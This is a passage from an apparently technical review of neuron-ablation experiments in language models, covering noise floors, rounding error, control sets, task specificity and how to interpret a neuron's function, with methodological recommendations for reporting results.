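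Mishra tried to measure how large the resulting error is in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, run in bfloat16, using the loss on the model's reasoning tokens as the readout. To find the measurement floor, Mishra made a sham change, a disturbance about as large as a rounding error that removed nothing, and the loss moved by 0.0001. The median effect of ablating a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that.

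Real ablations usually moved the loss less than sham ones, which is odd. Perhaps the sham change disturbed more of the network than ablating a single neuron does. Mishra doesn't describe where the sham change was applied or how many times, so the noise floor is best read as an order of magnitude. It also applies only to this model, precision and amount of text.

Mishra also used a split-half test, which doesn't depend on the sham change. It scores the same neurons on each half of the data and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation should be close to 1 if the scores measure something stable and close to 0 if they are noise.

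| Neurons ablated together | Split-half correlation | Prediction with additive effects and fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 (fitted) |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For larger groups, the correlation stayed above 0.8. The negative value for groups of three has no obvious meaning and suggests that the individual correlations are quite noisy.

Mishra concludes that importance can't be localised below about 100 neurons. But the last column shows that roughly the same thing would happen if every neuron had a real, stable effect and the effects simply added up. Suppose the effects vary randomly between neurons with a variance of 1, and each measurement adds noise with a variance of n. The effects of a group of G neurons then have a variance of G, but the noise enters only once per measurement, so the correlation between halves is about

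G / (G + n)

A correlation of 0.06 for single neurons implies that n is about 16. The correlation for groups of 100 should then be 0.86, not far from the measured 0.78. The prediction for groups of 30 is much too high, so this model is only rough. Still, it shows that the threshold of 100 depends on the noise as well as on the network. If the noise were ten times smaller, n would be 0.16, and single neurons should have a correlation of 0.86.

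The rise in correlation to above 0.8 for groups suggests that most of the noise comes from the measurement itself, as rounding error does. The correlation for single neurons would also be lower if each neuron mattered on some texts and not others. But if these differences were unrelated from one neuron to the next, they would grow with the group just as the real effects do, and grouping wouldn't raise the correlation.

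### Can rounding error reverse the sign?

Mishra ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons, one whole group at a time, and the loss rose for 45 of them. But when Mishra added up the effects of ablating the same neurons individually, the sum was negative for all 50 groups, so the two had opposite signs for 45 groups. The group's effect was also much smaller, with a median size of 0.105 times the sum. Mishra's explanation is that the effects of individual neurons cancel.

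Although the single effects are below the noise floor, adding up errors that are independent between runs and average zero could not produce this pattern. Such errors would make about half of the sums positive, and the chance of getting 50 negative sums would be about one in 10^15.

The effect of ablating a neuron is the loss after ablation minus the loss of the intact model. Suppose 100 neurons are ablated one at a time and compared with the same intact loss. If rounding makes that loss slightly too high, all 100 effects are too low by the same amount, and their sum contains the error 100 times. The effect of ablating the whole group together contains it only once.

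We can test this idea with another of Mishra's results, in which ablating random groups of 1%, 5% or 10% of the neurons raised the loss by 0.007 to 0.085. If the lowest figure belongs to the 1% groups, which would have about 2,509 neurons, the average increase is 2.8 millionths per neuron. The table assumes that every neuron has this effect and that the effects add exactly. It then includes a shared error, chosen so that the measured effect of ablating one neuron matches Mishra's median in size.

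| Millionths of a unit of loss | One neuron | Sum of 100 single effects | 100 neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2.8 | 280 | 280 |
| Shared error | −26.8 | −2,680 | −26.8 |
| Measured effect | −24 | −2,400 | 253 |

The sum is negative, the group's effect is positive, and their sizes have a ratio of 0.105. Mishra reports the same ratio, although the match is closer than we should expect given how rounded the figure of 0.007 is. A shared error of about a quarter of the measurement floor would therefore produce the whole pattern without any cancellation between neurons.

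This doesn't show that rounding was the cause, because real interactions could produce the same result. A group of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, so an average interaction of about half a millionth per pair would be enough. But then the single-neuron effects would also have to be real, so removing a typical neuron would make the model slightly better at predicting its own correct reasoning. That seems less likely than a shared error.

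A third possibility is that the single-neuron effects came from gradients. Mishra lists attribution patching, a gradient-based method, as the one used for neurons, and notes that its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablations. The sum of such effects would leave out the curvature of the loss, so it could also have the wrong sign.

Repeating the experiment in 32-bit precision could help separate these explanations. It has 16 more bits of precision than bfloat16, so each rounding error is about 65,000 times smaller. If the sums became positive and matched the group effects, rounding was the problem. If they stayed negative, either the neurons interact or the gradient estimates are wrong, and ablating each neuron individually would show which. The 50 groups contain only 5,000 neurons, so the number of runs is manageable. Comparing each ablation with the average of many sham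 runs, instead of one intact run, would take less computation and make the shared error much smaller, but it would only partly fix the problem.

Shapley values would not solve this problem. Dividing a joint effect of 0.00025 among 100 neurons gives about 0.0000025 each. If each increment has a random error of about 0.0001, reducing the error in each value to the size of the value itself takes 1,600 random orders, or 160,000 runs.

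### A thin tail of important neurons

The median does not indicate the size of the largest effects. Qin and colleagues repeated their ablations in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit precision and found almost identical results. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, for example, zeroing three critical units gave a perplexity of 1.73 million in all three formats. Changing the precision altered the loss of the intact models by between 0.00003 and 0.00017. An error of that size could hide the effect of ablating a typical neuron in Mishra's experiment, but it is negligible compared with a change in loss of 11.

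The forced-removal experiment by Cherilyn and Safaai suggests that a small group of hidden neurons is very important. It covers the top 1% of neurons in each layer by loss proxy, or 4,576 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. All three pruned models in the table have lost half of their feed-forward neurons.

| Neurons removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0 |
| Those with the lowest loss proxies | 55.8 | 2.2 |
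| A random half | 17,428 | 7.9 |
| The top 4,576, then others | 811,894 | 11.8 |

The top neurons make up only 2% of those removed in the last row, so we can't attribute all of the damage to them. Random pruning, which would remove about half of the top neurons, also severely damages the model. To isolate the top neurons' role, Cherilyn and Safaai removed 50% of neurons each time but varied how many of the top neurons were among them. Perplexity rose as they removed more of the top neurons. Their mean-replacement test, which also did great damage, is stronger evidence because it left the rest of the network in place.

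Cherilyn and Safaai also show how uneven the scores are. In a typical layer, the highest loss proxy was about 2,600 times the average. In OLMo-2-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, this ratio rose from 77 early in pretraining to 3,690 at the end.

This is compatible with Mishra's result. If the average effect of removing a neuron is 2.8 millionths, removing one with 2,600 times that effect would raise the loss by about 0.007, or 70 times the measurement floor. The two figures come from different models, and one is based on a proxy, so this is only a rough illustration of how a few neurons can be easy to measure when the median neuron is not.

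Mishra's data contain such a tail. Ablating the top 1% of neurons by estimated importance raised the loss by 0.70, more than eight times as much as ablating any of the random groups, even those ten times as large. The average increase per neuron was 0.00028, above the floor. The scores were good enough to find a set of important neurons, even though they couldn't reliably rank typical ones.

### The keystone-neuron controls

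Ji and colleagues compared removing their keystone neurons with several kinds of random removal. To match the collapse that 90 keystone units caused in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had to zero 144,064 random units, about 1,600 times as many. They also drew random units from one type of weight matrix at a time, to check whether the keystone units mattered only because of their location. None of these draws did much damage.

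A further test replaced each keystone unit with a random unit from the same layer and matrix. Accuracy again fell to zero, which shows that the collapse doesn't depend on using zero as the replacement value. But the test still removes the keystone units, and it also inserts the wrong signals in their place, so it isn't a control like removing ordinary units from the same layer would be.

The results also show that "collapse" depends on the measure used. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the keystone units reduced accuracy to zero on every benchmark, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Guessing would score about 25% on one of those benchmarks, a multiple-choice test, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read, while still predicting ordinary text fairly well.

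In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model that Mishra studied, zeroing 563 random units as a control raised perplexity on web text from 69 to 501, almost as high as the 521 for the keystone set. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 47.7% to 45.8%. The random draw may have included a few critical units. If zeroing a few units causes most of the damage, random controls will usually look harmless and occasionally disastrous, so a single draw isn't enough to serve as a baseline.

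### One neuron or a set

Nearly all of the evidence for critical neurons comes from removing sets. The table lists what each study removed.

| Study | What they removed | Number removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra | Hidden neurons | 1, and groups of various sizes |
| Cherilyn and Safaai, forced removal | Hidden neurons | About 229,000, including the top 4,576 |
| Ji and colleagues | Rows or columns of feed-forward and attention matrices | 22 to 11,483, depending on the model |
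| Qin and colleagues | Mostly units of feed-forward output matrices | 3 to 45, depending on the model |

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report the smallest set of hidden neurons known to cause a collapse, which is five neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. They worked in 32-bit precision and masked neurons at the gate, which removes the whole hidden neuron. They masked one more neuron at a time, starting with those that had the largest activations. On pictures of cars, perplexity hardly changed for the first four neurons, although the descriptions matched the pictures less and less well, and then jumped when they masked the fifth. Across ten kinds of object, masking the same five neurons raised perplexity to between about 2,200 and 4,900 times its original value.

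Adding neurons one at a time doesn't show whether all five were necessary. The fifth might have caused the jump alone, or the five might back each other up like the units Qin and colleagues found. Testing the fifth neuron alone would help distinguish these cases. Not every model has such a small critical set. In InstructBLIP, another 7-billion-parameter model that describes images, Lu and colleagues had to mask at least 1,200 neurons.

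In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied "super weights", individual numbers in a feed-forward layer's output matrix that are each one coordinate of one neuron's write vector. Zeroing the super weights that earlier researchers had listed for OLMo-1B raised perplexity 3,663-fold. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. They zeroed each model's listed weights together, so the results don't show the effect of each one. If a single coordinate does matter this much, removing the whole neuron would probably be just as damaging, but they didn't test that.

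Large weights aren't always super weights. When Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by magnitude in five other models, zeroing them had no measurable effect.

The clearest effects of single hidden neurons come from experiments with narrower measurements. Copying one neuron's activation restored half of GPT-2 large's preference for "an" over "a", and Stolfo and colleagues measured the effects of individual entropy neurons on the loss. These effects are much smaller than a collapse in performance, but they are well above the noise because the researchers knew where to measure them. A neuron that matters only before the word "an" may have no measurable effect on the average loss.

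### What to report

These results suggest some practical rules for anyone publishing an ablation effect:

- Measure the floor with sham changes to the same neurons, at the same precision and on the same text. Repeat them, and use their average as the baseline.
- Give the split-half correlation for the group size used in the study. A high correlation for groups of 100 doesn't justify a ranking of single neurons.
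- State the numerical precision. Before making claims about single neurons with small effects, repeat at least some of the ablations in 32-bit precision.
- State how many units were removed together and what counts as a unit.
- Compare the result with several random sets of the same size from the same layers, and report the spread as well as the average.
- If a small set causes a collapse, test each member alone and each set with one member left in. For four neurons, that takes eight extra runs.

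## What an ablation result shows about a neuron's function

Removing a neuron can make a language model worse at addition even if adding isn't the neuron's function. The neuron might support everything the model does, or removing any neuron with a similar effect on its layer might do as much harm. The neuron might also supply something that addition needs, such as recognising digits, without doing any adding itself.

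### From harm to function

The step from "removing this neuron harms the task" to "this neuron does the task" combines several claims, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the model needs the neuron for the task | Remove the neuron and test the task | Performance stays the same |
| The harm isn't general damage | Remove comparable neurons instead | They do as much harm |
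| Specificity: the neuron matters more for this task than for others | Test other tasks, and remove other tasks' neurons | Other tasks suffer as much, or other neurons harm this task as much |
| Sufficiency: the neuron can produce the behaviour | Remove everything else, or copy the neuron's activation into another run | The behaviour doesn't appear |

When two neurons back each other up, each is sufficient for the behaviour but neither is necessary. If the behaviour instead depends on a later neuron that activates only when two earlier ones are both active, removing either earlier neuron stops the behaviour, but neither can produce it alone.

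Specificity is easy to misjudge when some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. Suppose removing a set of "addition neurons" lowers the model's accuracy by 40 points on addition and 10 points on spelling. If removing the "spelling neurons" lowers accuracy by the same amounts, then the larger drop on addition occurs because addition is easier to disrupt, and it is not evidence that the "addition neurons" are specific to addition.

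Li and Subramani avoid this problem by comparing how much removing different sets harms the same task. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when they remove its own set, minus the average drop when they remove each of the other tasks' sets. In the example above, the gap is zero for both tasks.

### The dispute over selective units

Researchers working on image classifiers had argued about these steps before most of the studies of language models. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether the units that respond to one class of image are the ones that matter most. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

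selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The value is 0 for a unit that treats all classes alike and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured the loss on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of ablating it was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to have less effect. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that trying to understand a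 network through its most selective units could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but they also measured the effect on each class. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and has a unit that responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so together these two losses lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. An average over tokens similarly hides the effect of removing a neuron that rarely fires.

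By this measure, selective units did matter, because removing a more selective unit tended to do more harm to the worst-affected class. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Each class had only 200 test images, so picking the worst of 365 classes will always turn up some large drops in accuracy. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, zeroed one coordinate, and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit, so chance alone doesn't explain the drops.

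Which classes ablation harms also helps to identify what the unit does. The largest drop is on youth hostels, but "responds to beds" is a better description than "recognises youth hostels" because it explains the losses on both classes and matches the images that activate the unit most. We need both kinds of evidence because the losses also fit other descriptions, such as "responds to pillows".

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to using ablation to test whether a network needs to learn selective units. Removing a unit from a trained network only shows the effect on a network that has already learned to rely on that unit. Ablating single units can also miss the importance of selective units that compensate for each other's removal.

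They therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises or rewards the average selectivity of a network's units. Penalising selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, and accuracy changed by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to mixtures of units, and found that it had mostly disappeared.

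This shows that a network can classify images well without selective units. It is consistent with the finding about the bed unit, which concerns a network that already has such a unit and relies on it. The same network might not rely on such a unit if it were trained differently. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off units in one layer during training, removing any single unit from that layer afterwards did much less harm to the worst-affected class. An ablation result therefore applies to one trained model and is a poor guide to how models in general must work.

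### Neurons for a language

Much of the evidence for specialised neurons in language models concerns human languages. Zhao and colleagues attribute a neuron to a language if its impact passes a threshold on every document in that language. These neurons make up about 0.13% of the total. In Vicuna, removing them cut the average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 26.6 to 0.37. Removing random neurons instead gave a score of 26.7. The results for Mistral were similar, with the score falling from 25.8 to 0.21.

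This is strong evidence that the neurons are necessary, but the experiment tested each language only with its own neurons removed. It can't show whether removing the French neurons would also have ruined summaries in Chinese or English. The definition doesn't rule that out, since a neuron with a high impact score on all text would count as specific to every language.

In later experiments, Zhao and colleagues removed a language's neurons from one part of the model at a time, then tested the model in English as well as that language. The table gives the average change in Mistral's scores.

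| Neurons removed | Task | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 of 32 layers | Reading comprehension | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Attention, middle layers | Knowledge questions | −10.1 | −8.6 |
| Feed-forward, middle layers | Knowledge questions | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Last 3 layers | Summarisation | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The attention neurons in the middle layers were not specific to the languages that Zhao and colleagues used to find them. In Vicuna, removing them lowered performance by 24.1 points in English and by only 9.2 in the other languages. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason in English whatever the language of the question. We would also expect this result if these neurons were important for text of any kind, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

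The feed-forward neurons were more specific, but removing them had little effect. In both models, the other languages lost 2.0 to 2.4 points on the knowledge questions, compared with at most 0.5 when the researchers removed random feed-forward neurons from the same layers. The collapse in summarisation came from removing attention and feed-forward units together throughout the model, so it isn't evidence that feed-forward neurons alone are critical for a language.

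The early layers show the clearest specificity, but the Chinese reading comprehension result is not independent evidence of it, because Zhao and colleagues used that test to choose where the early layers end. They tried several cut-offs and kept the one that harmed English least and Chinese most. German and Spanish are a fairer test, and ablation still harmed the target language more than English. Removing the German neurons from Mistral's early layers lowered the German score by 6.2 points and the English score by 0.6, while removing the Spanish neurons lowered Spanish by 6.6 and English by 1.7.

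They also tested whether the damage came from neurons that a language shares with English. On mathematics problems, removing all of a language's neurons except those in the middle attention layers lowered scores in the other languages by 8.0 points. When they also kept the neurons that had passed the test for English, scores still fell by 6.1 points. English scores barely changed in either case. So most of the damage on this task came from neurons that had not passed the test for English.

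Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned only the neurons they had identified as specific to a language, using 400 documents in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili. Average scores in those languages rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but English scores rose by 3.5 points with no English training text. They attribute this to a clear division of labour between neurons. However, if the neurons were specific to Swahili or Thai, we wouldn't expect training them to improve English more than the languages in the training data.

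Chen and colleagues divided such neurons into two groups in 20 models. Shared neurons pass the threshold for all six languages studied. By their formula, a language's exclusive neurons pass it for that language but not for all six, so an "exclusive" French neuron may also pass it for German, English, Chinese and Thai, as long as it fails for Swahili. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Removing either group greatly increased perplexity, while removing the same number of random neurons barely changed it.

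In older models, such as the Qwen1.5 series, removing the shared neurons had about the same effect as removing the exclusive ones. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more. Chen and colleagues conclude that shared neurons in recent models have taken on functions beyond any one language, such as reasoning, and describe this as the emergence of abstract thought.

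Their measure exaggerates the difference. They divide the rise in perplexity from each group by the number of neurons in it, then take the ratio. Because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, this ratio can be enormous even when the difference in loss is moderate. If a model starts with a perplexity of 10 and removing the shared neurons adds 8 to the loss, perplexity rises by about 29,800. If removing the exclusive neurons adds 2, it rises by about 64. The ratio between the two increases is 4 for loss and 466 for perplexity.

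A simpler explanation than abstract thought is that the shared neurons are always on and act much like biases, since requiring a high impact score on every sentence favours such neurons. Removing a few thousand of them could wreck the model's output in any language even if they had nothing to do with reasoning. To support the claim about abstract thought, researchers would need to show that removing the shared neurons harms reasoning more than it harms simpler tasks, such as copying a sentence.

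### What a random control leaves open

Both studies compare the chosen neurons with a random set of the same size. This shows that removing just any 0.13% of a model's units would not break it. But the chosen neurons differ from the random ones in both their link to a language and their high impact scores. Most random neurons add little to the residual stream, so removing them changes little. If the chosen neurons add vectors 20 times as long, removing them might do more damage even if they had no particular connection with French.

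A matched control would separate these explanations. For each French neuron, we would look in the same layer for a neuron with about the same impact score on French text and an equally high score on English, Chinese and Thai. We would also match the neurons' average activations, so that zeroing them removes constant offsets of similar size. Contributions within a layer can cancel, so we should also check that removing all the French neurons in a layer changes its output about as much as removing all their controls.

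We would then remove each set and test the model on every language. If the French neurons are specialised, removing them should harm French and leave the other languages mostly intact, while removing the matched set should harm every language. If removing either set harms every language equally, the size of the neurons' contributions probably explains the damage. As with random controls, several matched sets would be better than one.

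Li and Subramani's control is closer to this but still not enough. They draw a random set from outside the chosen one, with the same number of units of each type. Matching by type matters when the units are a mixture of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. When all the units are feed-forward neurons, the control matches only their number, so the random neurons can come from different layers and have much smaller activations than the chosen ones.

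An easier solution is to use the neurons for one task as the control for another. If researchers choose both sets by the same method and make them the same size, both should contain neurons with large effects. If removing set A harms task A but not task B, and removing set B does the reverse, the result is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. They use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Neither general damage nor one task being more fragile than the other can easily explain this pattern.

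### Testing one task's neurons on another

Li and Subramani ran this kind of test on their six tasks. For each task, they used the set of units that appeared in the top-10% lists of at least half of the examples. They ranked the units once with integrated gradients and once with RelP, and tested both individual neurons and larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers). Besides the specificity gap, they measured reuse, the share of a typical example's list that belongs to the task's set.

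| Units | Specificity gap, integrated gradients | Specificity gap, RelP | Reuse, integrated gradients | Reuse, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole feed-forward layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Removing a task's own set of heads and feed-forward layers harmed performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's set. The sets for different tasks shared many units, and a whole feed-forward layer contains neurons that serve many purposes. But the neuron sets were highly task-specific and hardly overlapped, except between two science-question tasks from the same benchmark.

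But the neurons in a set are only about 4% of those listed for a typical example. Li and Subramani conclude that sets of neurons are too fine-grained to describe how a model does a task in general. The percentage may be low partly because the lists are long. A list of the top 10% holds at least 22,900 neurons in these models, and those in the lower part probably have tiny effects and are ordered mostly by noise. Accuracy fell by a large amount when Li and Subramani removed the neurons that do recur.

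The one exception was the task with prompts like the one about Mary and John, where removing the task's own neurons did not change accuracy. These neurons had high gradient scores in at least half of the examples, so a set of neurons can score highly with some consistency on a task without being necessary for it.

The two methods of choosing neurons also gave quite different sets for the same task. On average, only 16% of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both, yet both kinds of set were specific. One such experiment therefore does not show that a set contains *the* addition neurons, because a second set with mostly different members may pass the same tests.

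Han and colleagues ran a much larger test with their 46 tasks, in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They always ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on a different task, because the ablation was certain to do some harm to the neurons' own task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they didn't.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
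|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average of 25.9% depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19%. Some of the formal tasks, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words, are also so similar that shared neurons are unsurprising. But Han and colleagues found that less similar tasks within a domain, such as mathematics and computer code, also shared many more neurons than tasks from different domains.

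The near-zero figure for language neurons comes from counterfactual ablation. The researchers replace the neurons' activations on "86 + 15" with their activations on "86 + 16". A neuron that responds to grammar probably has almost the same activation on both, so the replacement hardly changes anything. The result shows that language neurons don't carry the difference between the two sums, but not that the model could do the sum without them.

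Mean and zero ablation don't depend on a difference between the two prompts, and they gave a similar pattern with smaller losses. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, a model made grammatical errors in its writing but mostly reasoned correctly. When they ablated neurons for physical reasoning, it wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This double dissociation is the best evidence here that sets of feed-forward neurons have specialised functions.

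Han and colleagues considered whether the groups might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning, since social tasks mention feelings and physical tasks mention materials. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning. If vocabulary alone produced the finer divisions, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too, provided that such a small model represents the words' meanings well enough. The researchers also found that the overlap between tasks' neurons contained information that the similarity of the prompts couldn't account for.

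None of these cross-task experiments tests sufficiency. The agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues found passed a sufficiency test that left the attention layers intact. The neuron that promotes "an" in GPT-2 large passed a more limited one.

### Naming the function

Even if a neuron passes all these tests, we still have to work out what it does. One approach is to look at the information its activation carries, but Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that this can differ from the information the model uses. They studied the 768 coordinates of the word vectors in a multilingual version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. These coordinates aren't feed-forward neurons, but the same problem applies to both.

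Antverg and Belinkov ranked coordinates by how much each one reveals about a grammatical property, such as number or tense. Two of their rankings came from classifiers trained to predict the property. The third compared a coordinate's average value on, for example, singular and plural words. This third ranking was not the best for predicting the property, but it was better than the other two at finding coordinates that changed the model's output when altered. They argue that a neuron counts as used for a property only if altering it changes the model's predictions about that property and no others.

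A neuron's activation can track a feature even if the network doesn't need that neuron to detect it. A well-known example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an older type of text-prediction network whose activation tracks whether a review is positive or negative. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a later study in which ablating this unit had minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Other units probably carried the same information.

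The name given to a neuron can also be wrong when the neuron does affect the output. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for feed-forward neurons in BERT that store particular facts. They worded each fact in several ways with the answer left blank, scored the neurons with integrated gradients, and kept those that scored highly across many wordings. Zeroing the activations of these "knowledge neurons" lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

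In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of search to grammar. They found neurons that affected agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, much as the neurons for facts affected factual answers. Altering the neurons shifted probabilities but usually didn't change the model's answer. They concluded that feed-forward weights store patterns that needn't amount to knowledge.

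If removing a neuron lowers the probability of "Paris" after words like "the capital of France is", the neuron could be storing a fact or only associating words. We can distinguish the two only with prompts where we would expect different results from each. For example, removing a neuron that stores the fact should also make the model worse at answering which country has Paris as its capital, while removing one that only promotes the word "Paris" should not.

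Li and Subramani warn that correcting a fact by changing particular weight matrices may affect other behaviours, because many tasks depend on the same matrices. They cite earlier evidence that such edits can have low specificity, and that finding where a fact has a causal effect doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit it.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating a hypothesis that ablation could refute. "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network" makes no specific prediction. "Removing selective neurons will lower accuracy" is better, but general damage to the network would also lower accuracy and so confirm it. Their strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, and that the drop will be larger for more selective neurons.

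A rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons than on single neurons. Researchers could test this by removing a mixture of neurons that responds to curves and checking whether that does more harm than removing single neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures, but their results don't settle this question because the mixtures weren't chosen to respond to anything. For a supposed French neuron, the equivalent test would compare removing the neuron with removing the direction in the layer's activations that best separates French from other languages.
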